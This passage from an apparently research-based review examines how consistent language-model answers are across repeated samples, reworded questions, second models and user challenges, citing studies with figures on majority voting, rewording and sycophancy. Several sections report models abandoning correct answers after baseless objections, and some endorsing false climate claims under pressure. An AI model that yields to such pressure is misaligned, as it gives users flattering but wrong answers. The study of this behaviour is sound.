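*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* notes that earlier studies had not measured the share of errors that repeat in every sample, but published AUROCs limit how large it can be. These stable errors can contribute at most 0.5 to the average and other errors at most 1, so the stable share can't exceed twice the difference between 1 and the AUROC. With reasoning on, Althoubi's smaller model scored 0.918 on MATH-500, so at most 16 percent of its errors could have been the same in all eight samples. On the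 other four sets the limit is 39 percent. GPT-4.1 did much worse on GPQA, where 71 percent of its errors had at least 80 percent agreement, although that is a looser standard than unanimity.

The share therefore varies greatly with the model and the kind of question. A user who gets the same answer five times has more reason to trust it on an open-ended mathematics problem than on a multiple-choice science question, where there are only three wrong options and the model may be especially likely to choose a particular one.

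### Asking a second model

If one model repeats an error, a different model may not. Tan and colleagues found that only 9.6 percent of the stable errors of Qwen2.5-14B were also stable errors of Llama 3.1 70B, a larger model from another company. On the rest, Llama may have been right, given a different wrong answer, or answered inconsistently, but its answers would usually have given a user some reason to look further.

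Other studies found much more overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. In one collection of 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. In another, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Faulty answer keys could account for some of this, since good models would tend to give the same correct answer and be marked wrong.

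A smaller check by Ding supports the same conclusion. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of 46 GPQA questions, and they chose the same wrong option on ten of those 14. Based on the models' general preferences for certain answer letters, about five matches would be expected.

The figures of 9.6 and 60 percent measure different things. Tan and colleagues started from all of one model's stable errors, including those on questions the second model got right, and counted a match only if the second model made the same mistake every time. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong, and compared single answers. The questions in Kim and colleagues' study also offered a short list of wrong options, whereas Tan and colleagues' models wrote their own answers.

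The difference matters to someone deciding how much weight to give a second opinion. Suppose a model's steady answers are wrong 10 percent of the time, and a second model gives the same answer in 80 percent of the cases where the first is right. If the second model repeats 9.6 percent of the first one's errors, its agreement lowers the chance of error from 10 to 1.3 percent. If it repeats 40 percent of them, the chance falls only to about 5 percent. Disagreement raises the chance of error to 33 percent in the first case and 25 percent in the second. Either is a good reason to check, though the first model is still more likely to be right than wrong.

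For the same reason, replacing the first model's answer with the second's is risky. Ma and Zhang (2026) tested this in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, using three open reasoning models and 150 competition mathematics questions. They took the first model's most common answer from 16 samples, then sampled a second model eight times and switched to its answer if enough of the eight agreed on a different one. A stronger second model could improve on a weaker first one, but no pair was clearly better than its stronger model alone. When five or six matching answers out of eight were enough to overrule the first model, using the weakest model as the second lowered the accuracy of both other models.

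Asking more models makes it more likely that at least one will answer correctly, but a majority vote may still result in a wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, although their majority vote did worse than the best single model.

### When majority voting makes answers worse

Majority voting within one model can also lower accuracy. As in the earlier example of questions with a common misconception, a vote over many samples settles on the model's most likely answer, right or wrong. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) and *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) both prove this. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 40 percent of the time, a vote of three samples is right 35 percent of the time, and a vote of 15 only 21 percent.

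Voting can lower the chance of a right answer on most questions in a set and still raise the average. For example, a model might be right 15 percent of the time on six out of ten questions, giving one particular wrong answer more often on each. On the other four, it might be right half the time, with its errors spread over several answers. A single sample is then right 29 percent of the time on average. A vote of very many samples gets the first six wrong and the last four right, for an average of 40 percent. The chance of success falls by 15 percentage points on each of the six questions and rises by 50 on each of the other four.

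Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, tested voting over 64 samples on GPQA with two small models. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6 percent of the questions for a Qwen model and 65.7 percent for a Llama model. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2 to 36.9 percent for Qwen and from 27.3 to 31.3 percent for Llama.

Bahuguna tried to limit voting to the questions where it helps by drawing eight samples and drawing more only if fewer than six agreed. This used about a third fewer samples but left accuracy almost unchanged. Even on the questions with the highest agreement, the most common answer was right only 52.5 percent of the time for the Qwen model and 28.6 percent for the Llama model.

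Bahuguna does not settle on a reason. Althoubi suggests that reasoning makes a model more likely to repeat the same wrong answer, but neither of Bahuguna's models was a reasoning model, so that can't be the whole explanation. Guessing probably matters more for the Llama model, whose single answers were correct barely more often than the 25 percent expected by chance. By the calculation used for Gemma, no measure of Llama's confidence could have had an AUROC above about 0.56.

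Voting is less likely to make a stronger model's answers worse, because its most common answer is more often right. In Althoubi's experiments, voting almost never gave the wrong answer to a problem that a model usually solved. Althoubi also tried weighting the votes by various signs of confidence, but this was not significantly better than a plain majority vote in any of 280 combinations of method, model and question set.

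One reason the most common answer can be wrong is that none of the sampled answers is right. In Ma and Zhang's experiment, the most common of 16 answers was right 78.4 percent of the time. In 57 percent of the cases where it was wrong, all the other answers were wrong too, so no method of choosing among them could have succeeded.

Answering the question again by a different method worked better. Ma and Zhang had each model write eight programs to calculate the answer, and overruled the vote if at least six programs agreed on a different answer. This corrected 2.6 wrong answers per 100 questions and made no right answers wrong. When the same model wrote eight more ordinary solutions instead, the same rule hardly ever changed the outcome.

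## Stability when the question is reworded

Two people who want the same fact rarely type the same sentence. If a model's answer depends on the wording, one person may always get the right answer and the other always a wrong one, and neither will discover this by repeating their own question. To find such cases, researchers ask a model the same question in several wordings, each in a new conversation, and compare the answers.

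### What makes a rewording fair

A rewording is a fair test only if it has exactly the same correct answers as the original. "In what year did people first cross the Brooklyn Bridge?" differs from asking when the bridge opened, because workmen crossed it earlier. A reworded mathematics problem that leaves out a number may have no correct answer. The new version also mustn't hint that an earlier answer was wrong, because that would turn it into a challenge.

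In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 mini to write the rewordings and discarded any that shared 80 percent or more of their words with the original. They then used GPT-4.1 mini to check whether each remaining rewording asked for exactly the same information as the original, and another model to check that the two implied each other. Human annotators examined about 1,250 pairs and agreed with 92 to 98 percent of the results, depending on the question set.

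These checks are fairly strict, but a few faulty rewordings can still distort the results if researchers count a question as inconsistent whenever any two of its answers differ. If 3 percent of rewordings change a question's meaning, and each question has seven rewordings, about 19 percent of questions will have at least one faulty rewording.

### False instability from grading

A rigid grader can also make a model look unstable. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six question sets, using 12 templates for each set. The templates varied the instructions and the answer format but not the question.

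One of the sets, ARC-Challenge, has multiple-choice science questions. A common way to grade these ignores the model's written reply and counts the option the model gives the highest probability as its answer. By this method, Google's Gemma 2 got from 25 to 90 percent of the questions right, depending on the template. Hua and colleagues then had another language model read the written replies and decide whether each matched the correct answer. The standard deviation of Gemma's accuracy across templates fell from 28 percentage points to 0.5.

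Grading by word overlap has a similar problem, because "Fifty years" gets only half credit if the answer key has "50 years". But on a set of mathematics problems, an automatic grader that recognised equivalent expressions gave results as stable as the language model's.

Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity to rewording comes from grading. That is convincing for average scores, but a steady average can hide changes on individual questions. Human annotators marked the answers to 50 questions from each set. On 73 percent of the questions, the answers under the 12 templates were either all right or all wrong. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the figure was only 52 percent.

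### How much answers move

*Same Question, Different Answers* reworded the questions themselves and tested 13 models on four question sets: SimpleQA (short, difficult factual questions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MATH-500. The researchers used greedy decoding, so chance had little effect. The table shows their results for GPT-4.1.

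| | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the original wording | 38.3% | 76.3% | 94.0% | 94.4% |
| Right on average over all wordings | 37.4% | 73.7% | 89.7% | 90.5% |
| Original wording differs from the majority | 13.9% | 9.1% | 3.1% | 4.9% |
| At least two wordings differ | 29.7% | 21.0% | 15.1% | 7.7% |

The third row, the mismatch rate, gives the share of questions on which the verdict for the original wording differed from the most common verdict. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1's mismatch rate was 14 percent, but its average accuracy hardly changed because gains on some questions cancelled out losses on others. The highest rate in the study was 23.3 percent, for a Qwen 3 model with only 0.6 billion parameters on MATH-500.

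The researchers counted declining to answer as a separate verdict, so many mismatches on the factual questions don't involve a right answer. On SimpleQA, a slightly larger Qwen 3 model got only about 1 percent of the questions right but had a mismatch rate of 21.8 percent. At least nine in ten of its mismatches must therefore have been between a wrong answer and no answer.

The GSM8K results also look suspicious because the strongest models lost about as much accuracy as the weakest. Averaging over all wordings lowered every model's accuracy by 3.3 to 6.4 points. If sensitivity to wording had caused the drop, one would expect the strongest models to lose much less. A simpler explanation is that roughly one rewording in twenty damaged the problem. That would also explain why GPT-4.1's accuracy by majority verdict fell by only 0.4 points, since one bad version rarely changes the majority verdict.

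In their later study, Faghih and colleagues separated the effect of wording from the effect of chance. They asked four models 402 questions, each worded seven ways, and sampled five answers to each wording at a temperature of 0.7. On TruthfulQA, two answers from Qwen 3 8B differed in correctness 6.6 percent of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2 percent of the time when it was different. Rewording produced more disagreement than repetition in 11 of 12 combinations of model and question set. The exception was a Llama model that got only about 1 percent of SimpleQA questions right, so there were few correct answers for rewording to change.

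The gap between the two rates has a simple meaning. Suppose a model answers one wording correctly with probability p and another with probability q. Two answers to different wordings disagree with probability p + q − 2pq. Two answers to the same wording disagree, on average over the two wordings, with probability p + q − p² − q². The difference is

p² + q² − 2pq = (p − q)²

This can't be negative, so in the long run rewording must change answers at least as much as repetition does. For Qwen the gap was 10.6 points, so the chance of a right answer typically differed by about 33 percentage points (the square root of 0.106) between two wordings of a question. That chance probably hardly changed for most questions and changed completely for a few.

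Faghih and colleagues also gave more than twenty models a larger set of questions. The median model answered 55 percent of the TruthfulQA questions correctly under some wordings but not others. For the mathematics problems, the figure was 20 to 24 percent. A question counts toward these figures even if only one wording changed the result, so faulty rewordings may have inflated them.

How much this matters depends on what the user needs. A programmer who can test each attempt needs only one success, while a company that answers thousands of customers needs every wording to work. GPT-5.4 mini and a small Qwen 3 model had nearly the same average accuracy on a test of using software tools, but GPT-5.4 mini was 9.6 points ahead when all five wordings had to succeed and 6.8 points behind when only one had to. About half of the closely matched pairs of models switched order in this way.

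### Newer models

Most of the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier. In November 2026, Mikaelson and colleagues published results for four newer models, which were given a single choice between a fixed number of tokens (a make-believe currency) and a 50 percent chance of 20 tokens. They varied the fixed number from 5 to 15 to estimate when each model would switch from the gamble to the guaranteed tokens. They then rewrote the prompt in 37 ways and, separately, added one of 31 sentences that shouldn't affect the choice.

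The table shows, in tokens, how much the switching point varied. The first column is a standard deviation, and the others give the largest difference among the 80 percent of versions that varied least.

| Model | Same prompt repeated | Prompt rewritten | Sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.030 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.034 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.312 | 0.860 | 0.907 |

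Higher numbers mean less stability, so Opus 5 was the least stable of the four. The paper describes it as more stable than the others, which seems to be a mistake. The other three hardly changed. In a comparison of 15 OpenAI models, newer generations were mostly more stable than older ones.

This is encouraging, but models can base this choice on an obvious calculation, that the gamble is worth 10 tokens on average. Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models are steadier because they are more likely to decide this way. A model can't use such a calculation to work out where someone was born. The experiment also can't show whether stable answers are more often right, because preferring a sure thing isn't a mistake.

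*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that have right answers and are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, three questions in each family vary the wording, objects or layout of the first, so they aren't all just rewordings.

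The five best models were right on 96 to 98 percent of single tries. When they had to succeed consistently across a family, their average fell to 85.8 percent, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4 percent. Occasional errors scattered over many families could explain nearly all of this drop, because four independent tries that each succeed 96 to 98 percent of the time will all succeed only 85 to 92 percent of the time. If a model's errors had been concentrated in a few families that it always failed, its score would have stayed close to its single-try accuracy.

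All five models succeeded at least once in every family, so none completely lacked any of the skills. Nearly three quarters of the models' wrong answers were on visual perception. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once, so error rates on easy questions in general are probably lower.

### Whether stable answers are more often right

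Stability would be evidence of correctness if right answers changed less often than wrong ones when the wording or context changed. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, tested this with Cross-Contextual Consistency (C3), which puts a neutral sentence before the unchanged question. The sentence has to stay on the general topic without giving information about the answer. For example, they put a sentence about tourists at an ancient castle before an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace.

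They drew 30 answers to the plain question and 30 with added sentences, then measured how far the two sets differed. Their main measure, the maximum mean discrepancy, compares how similar answers are within each set with how similar they are between the sets:

D² = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

Here y and y′ are answers to the plain question, z and z′ are answers with an added sentence, k is the similarity of two answers, and E is the average. In the simplest case, k is 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't, and D² is the sum of the squared changes in each answer's share when a sentence is added. Suppose a model answers 1883 in 90 percent of cases and 1884 in 10 percent, and the added sentences change this to 60 and 40 percent. D² is 0.3² + 0.3², or 0.18. To get C3, Wu and colleagues rescale the distance to between 0 and 1 and subtract it from 1, so a high C3 means a small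 shift.

C3 measures how much the distribution of a model's answers shifts when sentences are added, not how much the answers vary within each condition. A model that split its answers 60 to 40 both with and without the added sentences would have a perfect C3 over enough samples, although its answers would often contradict each other. A model that gave the same wrong answer in both conditions would also get a perfect score.

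The table compares C3 with agreement among repeated answers and agreement among answers to different wordings. The figures are AUROCs averaged over 16 models.

| Question set | Repetition | Rewording | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple arithmetic (SVAMP) | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.917 |
| Facts in long answers (FActScore) | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.873 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.847 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.823 |
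| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.722 |
| High-school statistics (MMLU) | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.597 |

Stability is a good sign of correctness in simple arithmetic but a poor one in statistics. The two lowest rows are the multiple-choice sets, where lucky guesses limit how well any such measure can predict correctness. Wu and colleagues also found a cluster of statistics questions that models consistently got wrong, which suggests shared misconceptions.

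In a check on the statistics questions, the added sentences didn't make models more or less accurate overall. Some could still have raised accuracy and others lowered it, so this doesn't prove that every sentence was neutral.

### Why more movement can be less informative

Rewording the question predicted correctness slightly worse than repeating it on all six question sets, by 0.009 to 0.034. This is puzzling because rewording changes answers more, and one might expect a test that exposes more instability to catch more errors.

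A test can separate right answers from wrong ones only if it changes the wrong ones more often. Suppose a model is right 80 percent of the time. When a user repeats a question, 10 percent of the model's right answers and 40 percent of its wrong answers change. When the user rewords the question, 30 percent of the right answers and 55 percent of the wrong answers change. Rewording produces more changes, but each is weaker evidence of an error. A change after repetition lowers the probability that the first answer was right from 80 to 50 percent, while a change after rewording lowers it only to 69 percent. The AUROC is 0.65 for repetition and 0.625 for rewording.

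Wu and colleagues' explanation is that the language models writing the rewordings sometimes change a question's meaning. That would produce the effect in the example, because a faulty rewording can change the answer even when the model being tested was right about the original question. Real sensitivity to wording would do the same if it affected questions that the model mostly gets right. Repeating the comparison with rewordings checked as strictly as those in *Same Question, Different Answers* could test these explanations.

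C3's better results suggest that varying the input can be informative when the question itself stays intact. The comparison is imperfect because C3 needs a second set of answers and measures a shift between sets rather than agreement within one. A simpler measure of distance gave similar results, so the advantage doesn't depend on the particular formula. But C3 did worse than repetition for four of the 16 models on the statistics questions, and GPT-4.1 nano did better with rewording (0.704) than with repetition (0.662) on the common-sense questions.

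The differences between these methods are small compared with those between subjects. All three generally did better than asking the model how confident it was, which had an average AUROC between 0.49 and 0.54 on every question set.

### Are consistent models more accurate?

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 34 models about 53,000 multiple-choice questions, each in its original wording and five others. On average, a model gave more than one answer to between 15 and 30 percent of the questions, depending on the question set. More consistent models tended to be less accurate among those with up to 15 billion parameters (a correlation of −0.51), but more accurate among larger models (0.79).

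The six weakest models had nearly identical scores on every question set, all close to the 25 percent expected by chance. This would happen if each model always picked the same option, whatever the question, which would make it perfectly consistent but nearly useless. So the negative correlation doesn't mean that consistency makes small models worse, and it might be quite different without these six.

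The positive correlation comes from only about eight models, two of which are versions of the same Llama model. Lunardi and colleagues plotted each model once for each of the six question sets, which makes nearly 50 points, but the six results from one model aren't independent of each other. A correlation of 0.79 would be compatible with true values from about 0.65 to 0.88 if there were 48 independent points, but the range widens to about 0.19 to 0.96 if there are only eight.

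Accuracy and consistency across wordings must also be somewhat correlated among good models, because inconsistency limits accuracy, as it does for repeated answers. A model that is wrong 5 percent of the time under each of six wordings must be right under all six on at least 70 percent of the questions. However, a very consistent model may be accurate or inaccurate.

*SCORE* (2025) reports that more accurate models were generally more consistent, but that a model's size alone did not predict either well. Mistral Large, with 123 billion parameters, was no more consistent on one set of questions than a Llama model with 70 billion.

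*Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) compared models on clinical questions. Gemma 2 was the most consistent but the least accurate, with 33 to 43.5 percent of its answers correct. Llama 3.2 was less consistent but got 49 to 65 percent right. The paper concludes that consistency and accuracy are independent. It covers too few models to support that claim, but its results do show that the most consistent model can also be the least accurate.

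### Missing knowledge or uneven retrieval

A model that answers one wording of a question correctly and another incorrectly may have made a lucky guess, or it may have learned the fact in a form that only some wordings bring up. *Same Question, Different Answers* favours the second explanation. It treats a right answer to at least one wording as a sign of "latent knowledge", and by this standard some models had the knowledge to answer an additional 30 percent of the questions.

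That standard is generous. A model that guesses at random among four options will be right on at least one of eight wordings 90 percent of the time. The study's questions were open-ended, which makes lucky guesses rarer, but a model that has narrowed a date down to four years and guesses among them has about the same chance.

Comparing rewording with repetition gives better evidence that wording itself affects a model's answers. If a model guessed afresh each time, its answers would change as often when a user repeated a question as when the user reworded it. Qwen 3 8B's answers changed much more often after rewording, so the wording must have affected which answers it gave. This still doesn't prove that the model had learned the facts, because it could consistently give a different arbitrary answer to each wording.

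If models have knowledge that they fail to recall under some wordings, seeing several wordings at once might help. Faghih and colleagues tried this by having models reword SimpleQA questions in several ways before answering them. The table shows the results for four of the seven models they tested.

| Model | Right before | Right after | Wrong before | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% | 41.8% | 50.0% | 50.2% |
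| GPT-4o | 20.9% | 18.4% | 25.5% | 18.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2% | 12.3% | 39.5% | 68.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 2.7% | 4.0% | 48.3% | 76.3% |

Six of the seven models gave more right answers, which the researchers count as an improvement. But for GPT-3.5 and Qwen, the main effect was that they declined to answer far less often. For every 100 questions, Qwen gave about one more right answer and 28 more wrong ones, which looks more like a greater willingness to guess than recovered knowledge. Only GPT-4.1's result clearly suggests better retrieval, and its gain was small.

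A model may also have memorised the original wording of a test. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that rewording questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, lowered the accuracy of six models by an average of 7.0 points, and by 19.8 points in law and ethics. The paper attributes the drop largely to models having seen the exam during training.

Lunardi and colleagues likewise found that most models did better on the original wordings. Memorisation is a plausible reason, but faulty rewordings would also lower scores, because the answer key was written for the original question. If memorisation were the main cause, older exams should show the largest drops, since models have had more chances to see them. Lunardi and colleagues found only a weak tendency in that direction across their six question sets, and it wasn't statistically significant.

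How widely a user should doubt an assistant's answers depends on which explanation is right. If the assistant gives different dates because it never learned the right one, the user need not doubt much else it says, and rewording the question won't help. If it has learned the date but fails to retrieve it under some wordings, the same could happen with any fact it has learned. The user would then have reason to trust any answer it gives to a single wording slightly less, but also to try another wording before concluding that it can't answer.

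## Changing an answer when challenged

A user who doubts an answer often objects to it in the same conversation. When the user in the Brooklyn Bridge example said that 1884 didn't sound right, the assistant went back to 1883. It may have rechecked the date and found its mistake, or it may have switched only because the user disagreed. In the second case, it would have given up the correct date just as readily. If the user had quoted a newspaper report of the opening, that would have been new evidence and a good reason to change the answer.

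A simple count of changed answers doesn't separate good changes from bad ones. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy in longer conversations, judged 14 of 25 changes of position in one set of scenarios to be correct updates. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) scores two kinds of change separately. In "unsupported yielding", a model drops a right answer although the user has offered no new information. In "rational updating", it corrects a wrong answer after receiving relevant evidence. A model can also correct a wrong answer by checking its work after an objection that contains no evidence.

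### What a challenge is worth

A rational assistant that had already checked a date carefully would have almost no reason to change its answer after a bare "Are you sure?", but one that had answered too quickly would have a reason to check.

When a user says "You are wrong," the strength of that opinion as evidence depends on how often users say it after wrong answers and after right ones. Suppose an assistant is 80 percent sure that the answer is 1883, and users say "You are wrong" after 30 percent of wrong answers and 5 percent of right ones. The objection then lowers the probability of 1883 to 40 percent. This drop still might not justify a different answer, because the user hasn't suggested one. If six other years share the remaining 60 percent equally, each has a 10 percent chance and 1883 is still the best guess, so the assistant should keep it but admit to being less sure.

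A user who replies "I think it was 1884" is suggesting a different answer. The reply is independent evidence for 1884 in particular if the user looked the date up, but very weak evidence if they are guessing. If the user gives an argument instead, the assistant can judge it on its merits without knowing anything about the user.

How often models change their answers depends on the type of challenge. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models changed 4 to 11 percent of their answers when asked "Are you sure?" and 15 to 34 percent when given a false counterclaim. *Who Flips?* (2026) had models write a few sentences of reasoning for a wrong option, then presented the reasoning to a model that had just answered the question correctly. Models gave up 20.9 to 80.8 percent of their right answers, depending on the subject. This is a hard test,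 because a model that can't find the flaw in a coherent argument has some reason to accept it.

Scripted objections also differ from ordinary ones in what they indicate about an answer. Researchers usually object to every answer, so the objection is no evidence either way, or only to right answers, so it is a sign that the answer is right. Nothing in the conversation shows the model which answers the researchers object to. If people normally object more often to mistakes, a model that gives some weight to objections may do badly in these experiments and still be fairly sensible in everyday use. To find out whether a model changes its answers too readily, researchers have to state how strongly an objection indicates a mistake.

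### Showing or hiding the first answer

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tested this with an invented adviser. The main experiment gave Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, 2,000 two-option questions about the latitudes of cities, such as whether Ban Pa Sak is at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees.

In a second prompt, the researchers then told Gemma that another language model had answered the same question and was right a stated percentage of the time, from 50 to 100. The other model didn't exist, so they could make its answer agree with Gemma's, oppose it, or appear only as "xx", which they called neutral advice. They also either showed Gemma its own first answer or replaced it with "xx". The first answer can't be hidden this way from human volunteers, because they would remember it. The researchers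 measured Gemma's confidence by the probabilities it assigned to the two options, after adjusting them for calibration.

The table shows how often Gemma's second answer differed from its first. The figure of 12 percent is calculated from the others.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed | almost never | never |
| Neutral | about 12% | never |
| Opposed | 85.0% | 39.2% |
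| All three | 32.5% | 13.1% |

Gemma repeated its first answer every time when it could see that answer and the advice was neutral. It got only about three quarters of such questions right, so roughly a quarter of the repeated answers were wrong. Right and wrong answers were equally likely to be repeated (a likelihood ratio of one), so a user who asked Gemma to confirm a latitude in the same conversation would have learned nothing about whether it was correct.

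In a separate test, Gemma had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. It changed 74.5 percent of these planted errors but only 8.8 percent of its own answers, so it wasn't just copying the answer it was shown. In the latitude task, when the researchers told Gemma that the first answer had come from another model, showing that answer no longer made a change less likely. Seeing an answer labelled as its own raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 21 percentage points, although this added no information about the city. Kumaran and colleagues compare this to choice-supportive bias, people's tendency to think better of an option once they have chosen it.

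When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, opposing advice lowered its confidence on average 2.6 times as much as it should have under Bayes's theorem, while agreeing advice raised it by roughly the right amount. Suppose a model is 80 percent sure of an answer and hears that an adviser who is right 70 percent of the time disagrees. Its confidence should fall to 63 percent, so it should keep the answer. A fall 2.6 times as large would take it to about 36 percent, and it would switch.

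On a question with two options, a rational answerer should switch only if the adviser is more likely to be right than its own first answer. The table compares this rule with Gemma's behavior when its first answer was hidden, giving the confidence below which Gemma switched more than half the time.

| Stated accuracy of opposing advice | A rational answerer switches below | Gemma usually switched below |
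|---|---|---|
| 50% | never switches | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Gemma usually reversed answers it held with less than 77 percent confidence when it was given advice no more accurate than a coin toss. This is irrational, but it makes a reversal informative. The answers Gemma reversed were probably ones it had been less confident in, and its confidence was a good guide to whether it was right (an AUROC of 0.88). Stronger advice reversed nearly every answer, so, at least in this setting, a weak objection was a better test of the first answer than a strong one.

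GPT-4o changed its answers more readily. When it could see its first answer, it changed only 0.7 percent of answers after neutral advice but 84 percent after opposing advice. Some of those changes were rational, because the researchers often described the adviser as highly accurate. Even so, GPT-4o would nearly always have confirmed an answer if a user asked it to, and would usually have reversed it if the user quoted a source that disagreed.

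All of these models are old now, and Gemma had to reply with a single letter. A model that can write out its reasoning has a chance to find a mistake.

### Repeated challenges

Researchers began testing models with plain objections a few years earlier. In the FlipFlop experiment of 2023, Philippe Laban and colleagues challenged ten models with five different wordings and found that even "Are you sure?" led the models to revise answers, often for the worse. In the same year, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in several companies' assistants. They suggested that it arises because companies train assistants partly on people's ratings of replies, and people tend to prefer replies that match their own beliefs.

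*Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (He, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of repeating the same challenge for nine turns. On a set of mathematics questions, "You are wrong" lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy from 41.0 percent to as low as 29.1 percent, and "Are you sure?" lowered it from 41.4 to 36.4 percent. When the researchers repeated the question nine times without a challenge, Gemini's accuracy varied by less than three percentage points. So most of the loss came from the challenges, not the length of the conversation.

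The University of Arizona's *Study* (2026), which summarizes research in *Scientific Reports*, describes how seven models, from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-R1, responded to repeated false statements. Some alternately accepted and rejected the same statement, so the answer a user got depended on when the conversation stopped. All seven gave in more easily on obscure topics. Four corrected every error when they got a second chance, but a second chance can also lead a model to replace a right answer with a wrong one, and the summary doesn't report how often that happened.

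*Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested nine models on 700 multiple-choice questions. The researchers followed each correct answer with eight challenges in random order, including "Are you sure?", a suggestion of a specific wrong answer, a claim of expertise and an insult. The last column of the table is calculated from their counts.

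| Model | Right at first | Right answers given up at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | 95% | 52% |
| Grok 4.1 | 92% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92% | 40% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 89% | 5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83% | 6% |

Claude's first answers were right most often, but it also changed its answers most often when challenged. Someone who wanted a model that kept to its answers would have preferred GPT-5.1, although its first answers were right 12 percentage points less often than Claude's. In half of the cases where Claude gave up a right answer, it stayed wrong for at least two turns before returning to the right one, so a user who stopped during those turns would have left with a wrong answer.

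Naming a wrong answer was the most or second most effective challenge against every model. Claiming to be an expert was the least effective against most of them, perhaps because such a claim is easy to make. Li and colleagues challenged only right answers, so accuracy started at 100 percent and could only fall. Yet they report that several models were right more often during the challenges than at first, and take this as a sign that models used the extra turns to correct errors. Their experiment also can't show whether the models that kept their right answers would have kept wrong ones too.

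The same problem affects a November 2026 report on climate questions by UNESCO and University College London. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models, first with simple disagreement, then with claimed expertise and made-up evidence. All the models gave way, and some then endorsed false claims, such as that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. Heath reports in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* (2026) that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points.

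About eight in ten of the answers that changed, not of all the answers that were right at first, did so at the first disagreement. *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* (Das, 2026) describes the 31 to 35 points as the loss under sustained pressure, so the first disagreement probably accounted for 25 to 28 of them. That is still a lot for an objection with no evidence behind it. The later stages are harder to judge, because a model that can't check sources might reasonably give some weight to evidence that turns out to be fake.

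### Wrong answers compared with right ones

If an assistant is more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a right one when challenged, a change is evidence that its first answer was wrong. The ratio of those two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strong that evidence is.

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured how often four small open models corrected wrong answers and abandoned right ones when challenged. Each model chose one of four options on questions from MMLU and from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Lee then replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model could write a reply of limited length before giving its final answer. The last column of the table is the share of wrong answers corrected divided by the share of right answers abandoned.

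| Model and questions | Longest reply | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 tokens | 13.0% | 21.8% | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 tokens | 12.6% | 43.1% | 3.4 |
| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 1,024 tokens | 19.7% | 33.7% | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 1,024 tokens | 3.6% | 49.6% | 13.8 |
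| OLMo-2 7B, ARC | 1,024 tokens | 12.8% | 36.8% | 2.9 |

These ratios are lower bounds because Lee didn't count cases where a model abandoned one wrong answer for another.

Qwen3-4B got 66 percent of the MMLU questions right at first when it had room for a full reply. Its first answer was right at most 38 percent of the time when it changed that answer after a challenge, and at least 75 percent of the time when it kept it. Objecting would therefore have helped a user judge whether the first answer was right, even though the objection contained no information.

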